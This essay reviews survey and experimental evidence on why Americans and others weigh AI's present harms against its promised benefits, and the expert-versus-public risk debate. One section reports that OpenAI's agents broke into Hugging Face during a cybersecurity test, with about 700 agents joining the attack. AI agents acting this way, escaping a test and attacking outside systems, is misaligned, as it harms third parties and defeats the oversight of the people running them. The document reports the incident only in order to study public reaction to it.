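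Other polls with no such interest also find that Americans are most hopeful about medicine. In Quinnipiac's March survey, they split almost evenly on whether AI would do more good or more harm in health care (43% to 45%), but expected more harm than good in education, by 64% to 27%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances and concerned about jobs. So people are aware of the promised benefits. It is harder to tell how much those benefits affect their overall view of AI, because people can hope for a cure without expecting one.

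Distrust may explain some of the difference. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These leaders make most of the promises, so many Americans may doubt that the cures will come, rather than object to waiting for them.

In its March poll, Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been *proven* more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, so the benefit was neither delayed nor in doubt. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of distrust. It may be, but wanting both is also sensible if a doctor might catch some of the tool's mistakes, and Quinnipiac didn't tell people whether the pair would do better or worse than the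 tool alone.

### Many people fear a dependence they don't have

Anthropic tested whether people who worry about dependence on AI are already dependent by asking how disrupted they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of those who worried expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't. By these rough fractions, around a quarter of Americans would expect significant disruption, and more than half of that group aren't worried about dependence.

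Anthropic calls this "a mostly anticipatory fear". People may also worry on behalf of others. Teachers were among the most worried occupations, and a teacher who never uses AI can still see students hand in essays they didn't write. Or people who already dread dependence may avoid AI, and so have little to miss. Losing a tool can also disrupt people's work without showing that they have lost the ability to think, as when an accountant loses her spreadsheets.

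People who use AI at work every day worried less than people who never do about both dependence (46% against 62%) and job loss (54% against 70%). The Pittsburgh survey on driverless cars found a similar pattern. Using AI may reassure people by showing them its limits or by giving them skills that employers will want. But people who already like AI are also more likely to start using it. Anthropic thinks the low level of worry among its heaviest users probably reflects the outlook of early adopters.

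Other surveys give mixed results on whether people who use AI worry less about it. In a March poll by YouGov (2026) for *The Economist*, 39% of regular users expected AI's effects on society to be positive and 26% expected them to be negative. Among people who had seen AI used but never used it themselves, 62% expected negative effects. But Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans.

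Young adults are the clearest exception to the idea that using AI makes people less worried about it. Americans under 50 are about twice as likely as older Americans to use ChatGPT, yet those under 30 are the age group most likely to expect AI to harm society (48%, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over). They have more of their working lives ahead of them, which would make job loss a bigger threat whatever they think of chatbots.

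In Quinnipiac's March poll, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were both more concerned and more excited about it than those who said they knew hardly anything. Half were very concerned, compared with 31% of the less knowledgeable group, and 44% were very or somewhat excited, compared with 12%. If one overall feeling determined both answers, as the affect heuristic suggests, more excitement should have come with less concern. But these figures compare groups, so the excited and the concerned may be different people. People who say they know a great deal may also just have stronger opinions.

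### Before and after the July break-in

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Kasperson and colleagues would call this kind of event a signal. It injured nobody, but it suggested that a leading company couldn't control what it had built.

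By September a large majority of Americans said they were afraid of losing control of AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS found that most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

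Much of this was in place before July. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and in May 71% said so in another *Economist* poll by YouGov (2026). Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did, which probably lowered its figure.

Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives both before and after the break-in.

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
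|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

The share expecting more harm rose by 11 points in the year before the agents attacked Hugging Face, then fell by two points, which is well within the margin of error. The responses to this question therefore don't show that the break-in turned Americans against AI.

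That doesn't prove the break-in had no effect. The two polls were six months apart, and much else happened between them. Leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown, President Trump resisted one, and data centres became an issue in the midterm elections. Some of these events may have offset the break-in's effect on opinion. Opinion might also have dropped in July and recovered by September, much as support for nuclear power partly recovered within five months of the Three Mile Island accident. Also, nobody knows which of the people Quinnipiac called had heard of Hugging Face.

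The question is also a poor way to detect alarm, because a person could be alarmed by agents that escape a test and still expect AI to keep helping with her emails. Concern about human survival would be a better measure, but a September figure of 73% is hard to interpret without a comparable one from before July.

Interviewing the same people twice would at least rule out differences between samples. In a second survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) re-interviewed 1,241 of its winter respondents, but it finished on 19 July, too early to measure a reaction that built up over the summer. Even a well-timed repeat would need a comparison with people who hadn't heard the news, which researchers can create in an experiment by choosing what each participant reads.

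Party politics may also be influencing opinion. Pew found that between 2024 and 2026, a period in which the presidency changed hands, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. People in both parties live with the same technology and hear the same predictions about when its benefits will arrive, so present harms and delayed benefits can't easily explain that gap.

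The 73% figure is weak evidence that people worry about a catastrophe at least as much as about more immediate harms. The wording was "could potentially threaten", so someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably be somewhat concerned. When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous agents. Anthropic's respondents also worried more about criminals, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". Neither survey asked people to weigh a small harm today against a much larger one later.

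### Other countries are less worried

*How People Around the World View AI*, which Pew published in October 2025, found that across 25 countries a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, while 16% were more excited than concerned. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. So concern is more common than excitement in most places, but the large majority of worried Americans that pollsters keep finding is not typical of other countries.

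Countries differ even more when people compare benefits and drawbacks. In a 2024 survey by the pollster Ipsos, quoted in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of people in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos does most of its interviews online, and where many people lack internet access its samples are more urban and better educated than the population, so the true gap is probably smaller.

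Discounting doesn't easily explain this pattern. In a 61-country study, Ruggeri and colleagues found that people in poorer countries tended to discount later rewards more steeply. If impatience made people unenthusiastic about AI, Indonesians should be less enthusiastic than Americans. But Indonesians might see the benefits as already here, and a translation app or cheap medical advice is worth more to someone with few alternatives.

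## Do vividness and delay explain how people judge AI?

Polls can't show why people think as they do about AI, but experiments can get closer. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments testing the common complaint that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from the harm it already does. The experiments involved 10,800 people in total. Two took place in the United States, and the third was split between the United States and Britain.

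Each participant in the main groups read five headlines and the opening lines of their articles. One group read only about existential risks, such as AI escaping human control with catastrophic results. Another read about immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would be similar across groups.

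Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential risks differed from those of the control group. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and some would appear to be confirmed by chance, so they corrected their results for the number of tests.

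| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause a catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI can cause a catastrophe | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI can cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI can cause immediate harms | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact of immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |
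| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |

Reading about catastrophe made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing one. The only sign of distraction was the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, and it didn't reappear in the third, which had 4,800 participants. In the first experiment, concern about immediate harms rose slightly. These results fit the argument in the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that one worry about AI rarely crowds out another.

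People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This doesn't show that nearness matters, because the question was about the next ten years, and even a perfectly patient person who thinks extinction is unlikely in that time would give the same answer. The two kinds of harm also differ in more than timing, since AI has already produced biased decisions, while human extinction would be unprecedented.

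On average, people rated existential and immediate risks about the same for impact, though extinction would be much worse than a biased hiring tool. Perhaps they put everything serious near the top of the scale. If they meant the ratings literally, they were neglecting the size of the harm, which is a different mistake from neglecting the future.

Participants also rated AI's benefits and expected them to have about as much impact as the harms, so they don't seem to have dismissed the benefits. But nobody asked them to weigh a harm against a benefit or to judge AI overall. The tests were about distraction, so they don't show whether reading about present harms made the benefits look smaller, as the affect heuristic predicts. Hoes and Gilardi have released their data, which somebody could use to check this.

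A person can give two worries the highest possible rating, but a parliament has limited time to debate them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not settle how existential warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Which harms would make people act?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about worries over AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for regulation of AI. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and people picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition. Everyone answered 15 questions, so they saw each message about three times.

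Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children and then weapons of mass destruction. People tended to reject messages about inequality and mental health, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to harms that feel concrete and immediate. The ranking only partly supports this. For most people, losing a job to AI is still a forecast. Inequality and damage to mental health are happening now, yet they scored below weapons of mass destruction. How soon people expect a harm therefore doesn't fully explain the order.

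Vivid writing didn't guarantee success either. One of the mental health messages read: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It did badly enough to pull the theme's average score below zero. Without it, the average would have been zero, because people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Trippenbach and colleagues think people need to see a connection to their own lives. But people aged 65 and over responded especially strongly to messages about jobs, though most people that age have retired. They may have been thinking of their children and grandchildren.

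The scores show only how each message did against the others, so existential risk could come last and still persuade many people. The test included no messages about benefits, so it can't show whether harms outweigh them. People also said what would move them to act, but they didn't have to act. In focus groups, people who cared a lot about jobs rarely saw them as a political issue and thought retraining was their own responsibility.

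The authors also have a campaigning aim, which is to turn anger about everyday harms into support for safety testing and independent audits. Those measures could also help prevent a catastrophe, so the authors have no obvious reason to want warnings of extinction to fail. But they chose the messages for the test, and they argue at length that such warnings won't work before presenting the test as confirmation. They also admit that they have no direct experimental evidence for their psychological explanations.

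Trippenbach and colleagues' best evidence for salience comes from Google searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the big public warnings of 2023, including a statement on extinction signed by hundreds of people, leading scientists among them. They rose in August 2025, along with searches for "AI suicide", after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. The story of one identifiable victim seems to have prompted searches that the earlier warnings had not. However, search figures don't measure what the searchers thought, and Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a burst of news can raise them briefly without producing lasting support.

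### Benefits people have seen and harms they expect

If people judge AI mainly by the harms they can see, their complaints should mostly be about harms they have encountered. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* is the strongest evidence against this. In December 2025, Anthropic's chatbot Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users in 159 countries, then classified whether they were speaking from experience or expectation. Experience could include seeing something happen to somebody else, but not reading about it in the news.

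The table pairs five benefits with the harms that go with them. Each figure is a share of all the people interviewed.

| Benefit | Seen | Expected | Related harm | Seen | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 30% | 3% | Mental decline | 8% | 9% |
| Better decisions | 19% | 3% | Unreliable answers | 29% | 8% |
| Emotional support | 13% | 3% | Emotional dependence | 5% | 7% |
| Saving time | 37% | 13% | Time savings that prove illusory | 17% | 1% |
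| Economic gains | 19% | 9% | Losing work | 4% | 14% |

Of those who mentioned learning as a benefit, 91% had already seen gains. Of those who feared that relying on AI would weaken people's thinking, 46% had seen it happen. Only about a fifth of those who feared losing work had seen that happen.

Unreliability was an exception, since 79% of the people who complained about it had experienced it themselves. Illusory time savings were another, and nearly everyone who raised them spoke from experience, often of checking the AI's work or being given more to do. A user can notice a false answer within minutes, but mental decline might take years to show, and one person's experience isn't enough to establish mass unemployment.

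Unreliability was also the most common concern when the interviewer asked people what could go wrong. Yet concern about jobs and the economy was the best predictor of how people felt about AI overall, so a harm that most of them only expected predicted their view better than one they had experienced. This is only a correlation, and people who dislike AI for other reasons may be quicker to believe it will take jobs.

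The people interviewed were active Claude users, who had presumably found it useful enough to keep using, so they were not typical of the public. The interviews left out people who had tried Claude and given up, and a translator who lost her work to AI may never have opened an account. Leaving these people out would make benefits look more common and harms more hypothetical.

The order of the questions could have had a similar effect. The interviewer first asked what people hoped AI would do for them, and only later what might go against those hopes. Anthropic acknowledges that people may therefore have focused on the positive and put less effort into the later answers.

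The wording may matter even more than the order. The interviewer asked about benefits in the past tense, as whether AI had "ever taken a step" towards the person's vision, but asked about concerns as how AI "could be developed" in ways that went against their values. People were therefore asked to remember benefits and to predict harms, so the questions probably created some of the contrast between benefits seen and harms expected.

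Anthropic replies that the interview can't explain everything, because people's tendency to mention both a benefit and its matching harm varied a lot between the five pairs. But that variation doesn't show whether people had experienced either one. A better defence is that many people described mistakes they had caught, which they would be unlikely to do if the wording had forced them to speculate about harms.

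Experience also varied by job. Educators were at least two and a half times as likely as the average user to have witnessed mental decline, presumably in their students. Among tradespeople, 45% had experienced gains in learning and only 4% had seen any decline. In Anthropic's survey of Americans, teachers also stood out for their worry about dependence, and these interviews suggest that worry had some basis.

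### Does risk weigh more than benefit?

People may see plenty of benefits in a technology and still judge it mainly by a smaller risk. To measure how much benefits and risks each count, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 Germans about 71 things AI might do or be in ten years. Each person rated a random 15 for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value. The table gives the average ratings for seven of the 71, on a scale from −100 to +100.

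| In ten years, AI … | Likely | Risky | Useful | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| improves our health | 19.7 | 5.2 | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47.0 | 20.9 | 32.3 | 16.0 |
| creates many jobs | −30.5 | 29.0 | 2.0 | −4.9 |
| destroys many jobs | 45.7 | 48.7 | −13.6 | −33.5 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | 42.3 | −29.4 | −43.4 |
| supervises our private life | 55.6 | 67.1 | −27.6 | −50.6 |
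| is misused by criminals | 67.7 | 68.4 | −27.0 | −66.1 |

Judged usefulness predicted overall value better than judged risk did. Across the 71 statements, an extra 10 points of usefulness was associated with about 6.7 more points of value, and an extra 10 points of risk with about 4.9 fewer. Together, usefulness and risk accounted for over 96% of the variation in value between statements.

Risk therefore doesn't weigh more than benefit, at least point for point. The same is true when the comparison is between people rather than between statements. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, averaged each person's answers. Among the public, a 10-point difference in usefulness went with a 7.0-point difference in value, compared with 3.6 points for risk. Among 119 academic AI experts, the figures were 6.2 and 2.0. The public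 was more sensitive to risk than the experts were, but both groups gave more weight to benefit.

The German public still took a negative view of AI, with an average value of −19.7, because they saw a lot of risk (34.7 on average) and little benefit (−5.2). When these averages are multiplied by the public's weights, risk lowers the average value by 12.5 points and the lack of benefit lowers it by 3.7. A small negative baseline accounts for the rest. Risk therefore lowered the average value more, even though each point of risk counted for less than a point of benefit.

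The same arithmetic helps explain why experts are keener on AI than the public is. If the public kept its own ratings but combined them as the experts do, its average verdict would be about −20, almost the same as now. The experts' formula gives risk less weight, but its lower baseline roughly cancels the gain. If the experts kept their ratings but used the public's formula, their verdict would be about zero, slightly better than their actual −4.0. On these figures, the two groups disagree almost entirely because they expect different things from AI, rather than because the public is more easily put off by danger.

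In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries about military uses of AI. They also found that the belief that AI is beneficial was the best predictor of support. Surprisingly, people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive too. The researchers suggest that some of these people think their country needs military AI because the world is dangerous.

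There are reasons not to take the German weights too literally. "Useful" and "positive" mean nearly the same thing, so a close link between them is unsurprising. People's overall feeling about AI could also produce all their ratings, and then the weights wouldn't show what caused the verdict. Many of the 71 statements were also unpleasant, such as AI deciding about people's deaths. In an interview for Dolan's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (2025), Brauner said the choice of topics, or "German Angst", might explain why the answers were so gloomy.

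Participants may not have followed the instruction to assume that each development came true when rating its value. They rated the destruction of humanity as less bad than the surveillance of private life, perhaps because they couldn't put aside how unlikely they thought destruction was. They also gave a slightly negative value to AI creating many jobs, which is hard to object to if it happens. They may have been reacting to AI in general and paying little attention to the specific development.

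Every statement was about the same ten years, so delay can't explain why people preferred some to others. Brauner and colleagues found almost no correlation between how likely people thought a development was and how they valued it (0.05), and took this to mean that felt distance doesn't affect such judgements. But likelihood is different from felt distance, since someone can be sure that the sun will burn out and still feel that it is a long way off.

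### Distrust, unfairness, lack of control and doubt

Other explanations don't rely on vividness or delay. Each predicts that some other change would alter people's opinion of AI even if the vividness and timing of every harm and benefit stayed the same.

| Explanation | Change that should make people more favourable |
|---|---|
| Distrust of companies | A public hospital makes the promise instead of an AI company |
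| Who gains and who pays | The people who bear the costs get a share of the gains |
| Lack of control | People can appeal against an AI's decision or refuse to deal with it |
| Doubt about the benefits | Good evidence that a cure will work, with no change to its date |

**Distrust.** Trippenbach and colleagues describe a 2025 survey of five countries in which 42% of people thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Trust in the companies' leaders is even lower in American polls. Distrust would also explain why people are so worried about deliberate misuse. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a survey of Americans, almost 40% were extremely concerned that somebody would use fake photos or audio to manipulate an election, while fewer than 30% were very or extremely concerned about robots caring for the elderly. But fake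 images get far more news coverage than care robots, so salience predicts this result too. A cleaner test would be to show people the same promise under different organisations' names.

**Who gains and who loses.** The five-country survey found that optimism about AI was concentrated among men and better-off people. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) found that fear of losing work to AI was unequally distributed in Latin America, though it also reports that the fear peaked in 2018, probably because of heavy media attention and a change in the question. Other evidence gives less support to the idea that attitudes to AI depend on who gains and who loses. Among the Claude users, 47% of independent workers had gained economically from AI, compared with 14% of employees of institutions, but worry about displacement was fairly even across jobs. Messages about inequality also did poorly in the Seismic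 test, except with people aged 25 to 34. People may worry more about losing their own income than about who gets rich.

**Lack of control** is a better-supported explanation. When Brauner and colleagues asked what should be the main focus of AI governance, 45% of the Germans chose human control and supervision, and the next most popular answer, transparency, got 13%. Jungherr and colleagues found that support for military AI fell as the machine took over more of the decision. In all nine countries, people were least willing to accept AI that kills without human approval. Vividness and delay seem unlikely to explain this, because a drone that waits for a soldier's permission is about as easy to picture as one that doesn't, and either could be in use soon. However, people may expect the second drone to make more mistakes, which would make this a judgement about risk.

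*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) used a design that could help to separate the effect of losing control from the effect of overlooking benefits. It described AI handling taxes, welfare claims or bail decisions, and every description of AI mentioned its advantages. Some versions also warned that people might be unable to fully contest the AI's decisions. If that warning lowers support, forgetting about the benefits can't be the reason.

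Many people may give little weight to a cure because they doubt it is coming. That seems a poor explanation in Sweden. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,026 people there, in which 82.6% expected AI to lead to major medical breakthroughs, typically within six to ten years. Only 40.3% expected a major improvement in living standards, and about as many expected mass unemployment. Doubt could therefore explain a lack of excitement about prosperity much better than a lack of excitement about medicine. The Germans similarly thought AI was likely to destroy many jobs and unlikely to create many.

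Fors Connolly and colleagues also grouped people by their pattern of answers. In the second-largest group, 42% of the sample, 81% expected medical breakthroughs and 70% expected mass unemployment. These people don't doubt the cures or think they are generations away. If they oppose AI, the most likely reason is that they expect it to bring something they badly want to avoid along with the cures. Only a quarter of those invited took the survey, so the group's real size is uncertain.

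### The missing experiment

To separate the effects of vividness and delay, researchers would have to vary independently how vivid an outcome is, when it happens, and whether it is a gain or a loss. Existing experiments usually vary one of these, or several at once. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), for example, AI experts read one of four texts, one of which was an emotional scenario set in the near future. If that text changed their minds, nobody could say whether the emotion or the early date was responsible.

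Some experiments have changed vividness alone. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) asked people what could go wrong with AI in medicine. Among people given no story, damage to health, loss of a service and invasion of privacy made up 79% of the answers. People who read stories named a wider range of harms, and those who also discussed the stories named the widest. So a story can change which harms people think of, as well as how they feel about them.

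*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) tested whether prompting people to think further ahead changes how they judge AI. It asked officials whether AI would be good or bad for the country up to 2100, after prompting some of them to think about children born in their community today. The prompt made no detectable difference to their answers, perhaps because the question itself mentioned 2100 and the officials were already thinking about the long term.

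*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether making a harm feel near changes what people want done about it. One study was about cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and the other was about cyberattacks on satellites (894 people). Some participants spent about six minutes writing a story with an AI's help about how the problem would affect their own lives. In the funding study, for instance, they imagined waiting 14 months to see a specialist. Others read a story by an expert or wrote with the AI about something unrelated.

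Compared with reading the expert's story, writing a personal one made the problem feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. But support for action rose by only 0.16 for science funding, compared with 0.54 for satellites. Making a danger feel closer by about the same amount can evidently have different effects on opinion. The two studies measured opinion with different questions, which may explain part of the difference. People may also have had firmer views about science funding, where the story had more effect on those who said they knew little about the subject.

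Both of those topics were harms, and neither study varied the date. A fuller experiment could use eight versions of a story in which hospitals let an AI set the doses of a drug. In the four harm versions, the AI's errors would take a year of healthy life from each of 1,000 patients. In the four benefit versions, it would catch doctors' errors and give 1,000 patients an extra year of healthy life each. Two versions in each set would be vivid, following a named patient, and two would be dry, giving only the totals. In each pair, the outcome would come next year in one version and in fifteen years in the other.

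Each participant would read one version and then give an overall verdict on AI. A control group would read nothing, to show how far each version moved opinion. Vividness matters if the named patient moves verdicts further than the totals do, and delay matters if outcomes next year move them further than outcomes in fifteen years. If the sign effect applies to AI, the extra fourteen years should reduce the benefit's effect on verdicts more than the harm's.

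Suppose the harm next year lowers the average verdict by 10 points and the benefit in fifteen years raises it by 4. Present harms would then appear to outweigh promised benefits, and we could use the other versions to find out why. If the benefit raised the verdict by 10 points when it came next year, delay would explain the difference, as it did for Ann in the imaginary example at the start. If it still raised the verdict by only 4, people would be giving more weight to harms regardless of when they came, as Ben did.

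If vividness moved verdicts by 0.2 standard deviations more for harms than for benefits, the experiment would need about 3,100 participants, not counting the control group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A difference half as large would require about 12,500.

Such an experiment would also have to account for doubt, because people may not believe a promise about fifteen years from now, however firmly the researchers state it. It would help to ask all participants how likely they thought the outcome was, and to tell some that a public hospital was responsible and others that an AI company was. Vividness is harder to equalise, because a detailed story about a patient in fifteen years' time has to be fiction, whereas Angela Lipps really went to jail. Researchers could make the present harm fictional too, but a story like hers may affect people partly because they know it happened.

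## Is giving present harms extra weight a mistake?

In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared the public's worries about pollution with those of its own experts. Radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents were among the public's five greatest health concerns, but the experts didn't rank either. The experts rated radon in homes a high risk, but the public put it near the bottom. The agency noticed with some concern that its spending seemed to follow the public's concerns.

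*The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001), a review of Slovic's collected essays, opened with this episode. Sunstein argued that when experts and the public disagree about a danger, the experts are usually right. People fear what they have heard about recently and what their friends fear, so governments spend heavily on small, dramatic risks and neglect large, dull ones. He wanted officials to follow the scientific evidence instead, and he has long favoured cost-benefit analysis, which adds up all of a decision's good and bad effects.

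Such a list should include effects that people forget. Sunstein cites Howard Margolis, who thought the benefits of a feared technology are often "off-screen". People who see only the hazard think "better safe than sorry", while those who see only the benefit think "nothing ventured, nothing gained". A government sees only the hazard if it closes its nuclear reactors without considering the smoke from the coal that will be burned instead.

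Slovic drew a different lesson from his own research, writing in 1987 that the public's idea of risk "reflects legitimate concerns that are typically omitted from expert risk assessments". Suppose skiing kills 100 people a year, and fumes from a factory kill 100 of its neighbours. The skiers chose the risk and enjoyed the skiing, while the neighbours had no say and the profits went to somebody else. A voter may know that the death tolls are equal and still want the government to deal with the factory first.

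Sunstein accepts some of this. People will pay more to prevent a death from cancer than a sudden death, for example. When the EPA assessed limits on arsenic in drinking water, it tried raising the value of the reduced risk by 7% because people hadn't chosen the exposure and couldn't control it. So cost-benefit analysis can take consent into account, although a 7% increase would hardly reconcile the experts' list of worries with the public's.

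Sunstein mainly objects that Slovic hadn't shown that these values explain people's fears. The researchers supplied the list of qualities, and people who already feared pesticides may have rated them badly on every quality. Among 90 hazards, smoking ranked ninth and marijuana 85th, though people choose to do both. Sunstein suspects that people are mostly trying to judge how many lives are at risk, but misjudge it.

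Nuclear power doesn't fit that explanation well. In 1979 Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported that lay people in Oregon estimated that it caused the fewest deaths of 30 activities in an average year, but still rated it the riskiest. Joe Biden, then a senator, made a similar point in 1994 at the confirmation hearing of Stephen Breyer, a judge who wanted experts to have more say over risk. Biden said Americans knew that coal dust killed more people than reactors did but feared reactors more. He thought it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to assume that a cost-benefit analysis would change their values.

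But people who would accept more deaths in ordinary years to avoid a nuclear disaster hold a factual belief as well as a value. The belief is about how likely the disaster is, and they can be badly wrong about that.

### Beliefs that express values

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) argued in *Fear of Democracy* that values and beliefs are harder to separate than this, because people tend to form beliefs about a danger that fit their idea of a good society ("cultural cognition"). Egalitarians who distrust big business worry about nuclear power, while people who admire private enterprise are more likely to think it safe.

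Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, gave an example in *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005). He thinks many Americans want strict gun laws more because they dislike what guns stand for than because they are sure the laws would save lives. In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* he applied the idea to nuclear waste. If someone is troubled by the thought of leaving permanent poison to her descendants, it doesn't help to tell her that they will probably find a way to deal with it. Experts know more than she does about the size of the risk, but they have no special knowledge of what kind of society the law should stand for.

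Sunstein replied that cultural cognition is one more way of making mistakes. According to Kahan in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), Sunstein thought it undemocratic for officials to neglect people's values, but not undemocratic to ignore their factual errors. This is a good reply. Suppose one neighbour believes a waste store will leak because she distrusts the company, and another believes it won't because he admires engineers. One of them is wrong, because whether it leaks depends on the rock and the containers.

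Kahan and his colleagues spent the next ten years testing whether careless thinking was to blame. If it were, people who reason carefully should disagree less, but those most inclined to careful reasoning were the most divided about climate change, fracking and carrying concealed handguns. About 80% of participants in a nanotechnology experiment had heard little or nothing about the subject. Feelings and cultural outlook explained more of the differences in opinion among participants who read some information first than among those who didn't.

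These results make it less likely that education alone will end such disputes. They don't show that the beliefs are sound, because a clever person may just be better at finding arguments for what her friends already think. Kahan himself said the nanotechnology study was not conclusive.

Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered Sunstein that a real commitment to democracy forbids dismissing the public's view of a risk. Officials can still reject that view after hearing it, and Kahan thinks they sometimes should, because some fears express ugly values. His example is a patient who calmly accepts the larger risks of an operation but is terrified of catching HIV from the surgeon. If the fear comes from contempt for people associated with AIDS, the state would endorse a prejudice by basing a law on it. Kahan and colleagues even suggested that the best defence of Sunstein's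 programme might be that officials who talk only about costs and benefits may keep cultural conflict out of safety regulation.

So far, AI divides Americans less neatly than guns do, since most people in both parties think it is developing too quickly.

### Good reasons to put the present first

Someone could agree with Sunstein about all this and still have good reasons to give a present harm more weight than a promised benefit.

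One reason to give present harms extra weight is the quality of the evidence. Angela Lipps certainly went to jail, whereas the cure for Alzheimer's is a forecast. A benefit with a one-in-three chance of happening should count for about a third of its full value, and for less still if the people forecasting it profit when others believe them, as AI companies do. But this doubt should be counted only once. Someone who cuts the cure to a third of its value and then triples the weight of the arrest because it is certain has counted it twice. One arrest is also much better evidence that such arrests happen than of how often they happen.

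Some harms can't be undone. A city that puts off buying facial recognition software can buy a better version later, but nobody can give Lipps back her six months. Waiting therefore has some value even when the benefits look slightly larger than the harms. How much value depends on what people lose by waiting, and those losses can also be irreversible, as when someone dies before a cure arrives.

The maximin rule, an extreme form of caution, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) considers whether governments should use it for dangers whose probability nobody can estimate. He doubts that anyone can say whether the chance of AI doing horrific harm within 50 years is 10% or 60%. He finds the rule attractive when the worst case is far worse than the alternatives and avoiding it means giving up little. With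 AI, however, ruling out the worst cases would also mean giving up "extraordinary gains" in health, safety and money. He adds that earlier writers used nuclear power and genetically modified crops as examples of where to apply the rule, and that both examples now look badly out of date.

It also matters who bears the losses. Suppose a technology gives 1,000 people $100 each and costs one person $50,000. In a cost-benefit analysis, that is a net gain of $50,000. Everyone could be better off if the winners compensated the loser, but usually nobody makes them. The loser has a fair complaint, and so does anyone who objects on her behalf. But the complaint is an argument for compensating her, and it counts against the technology only if compensation is impossible or won't happen.

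### Lives lost while a drug waits for approval

Officials who approve medicines can kill people by letting a dangerous drug through or by keeping a good one back. The victims of a dangerous drug can be identified, but when someone dies for lack of a good one, a doctor writes "heart disease" on the death certificate, and the family may never learn that a treatment existed.

Suppose a new heart drug would save 1,000 lives a year, but there is a 5% chance that it has a hidden side effect and would cause a net 10,000 deaths before anyone noticed. Two more years of tests would show whether it has the side effect.

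| Decision | Deaths if the drug is safe | Deaths if it is dangerous | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve now | 0 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Test for two more years | 2,000 | 0 | 1,900 |

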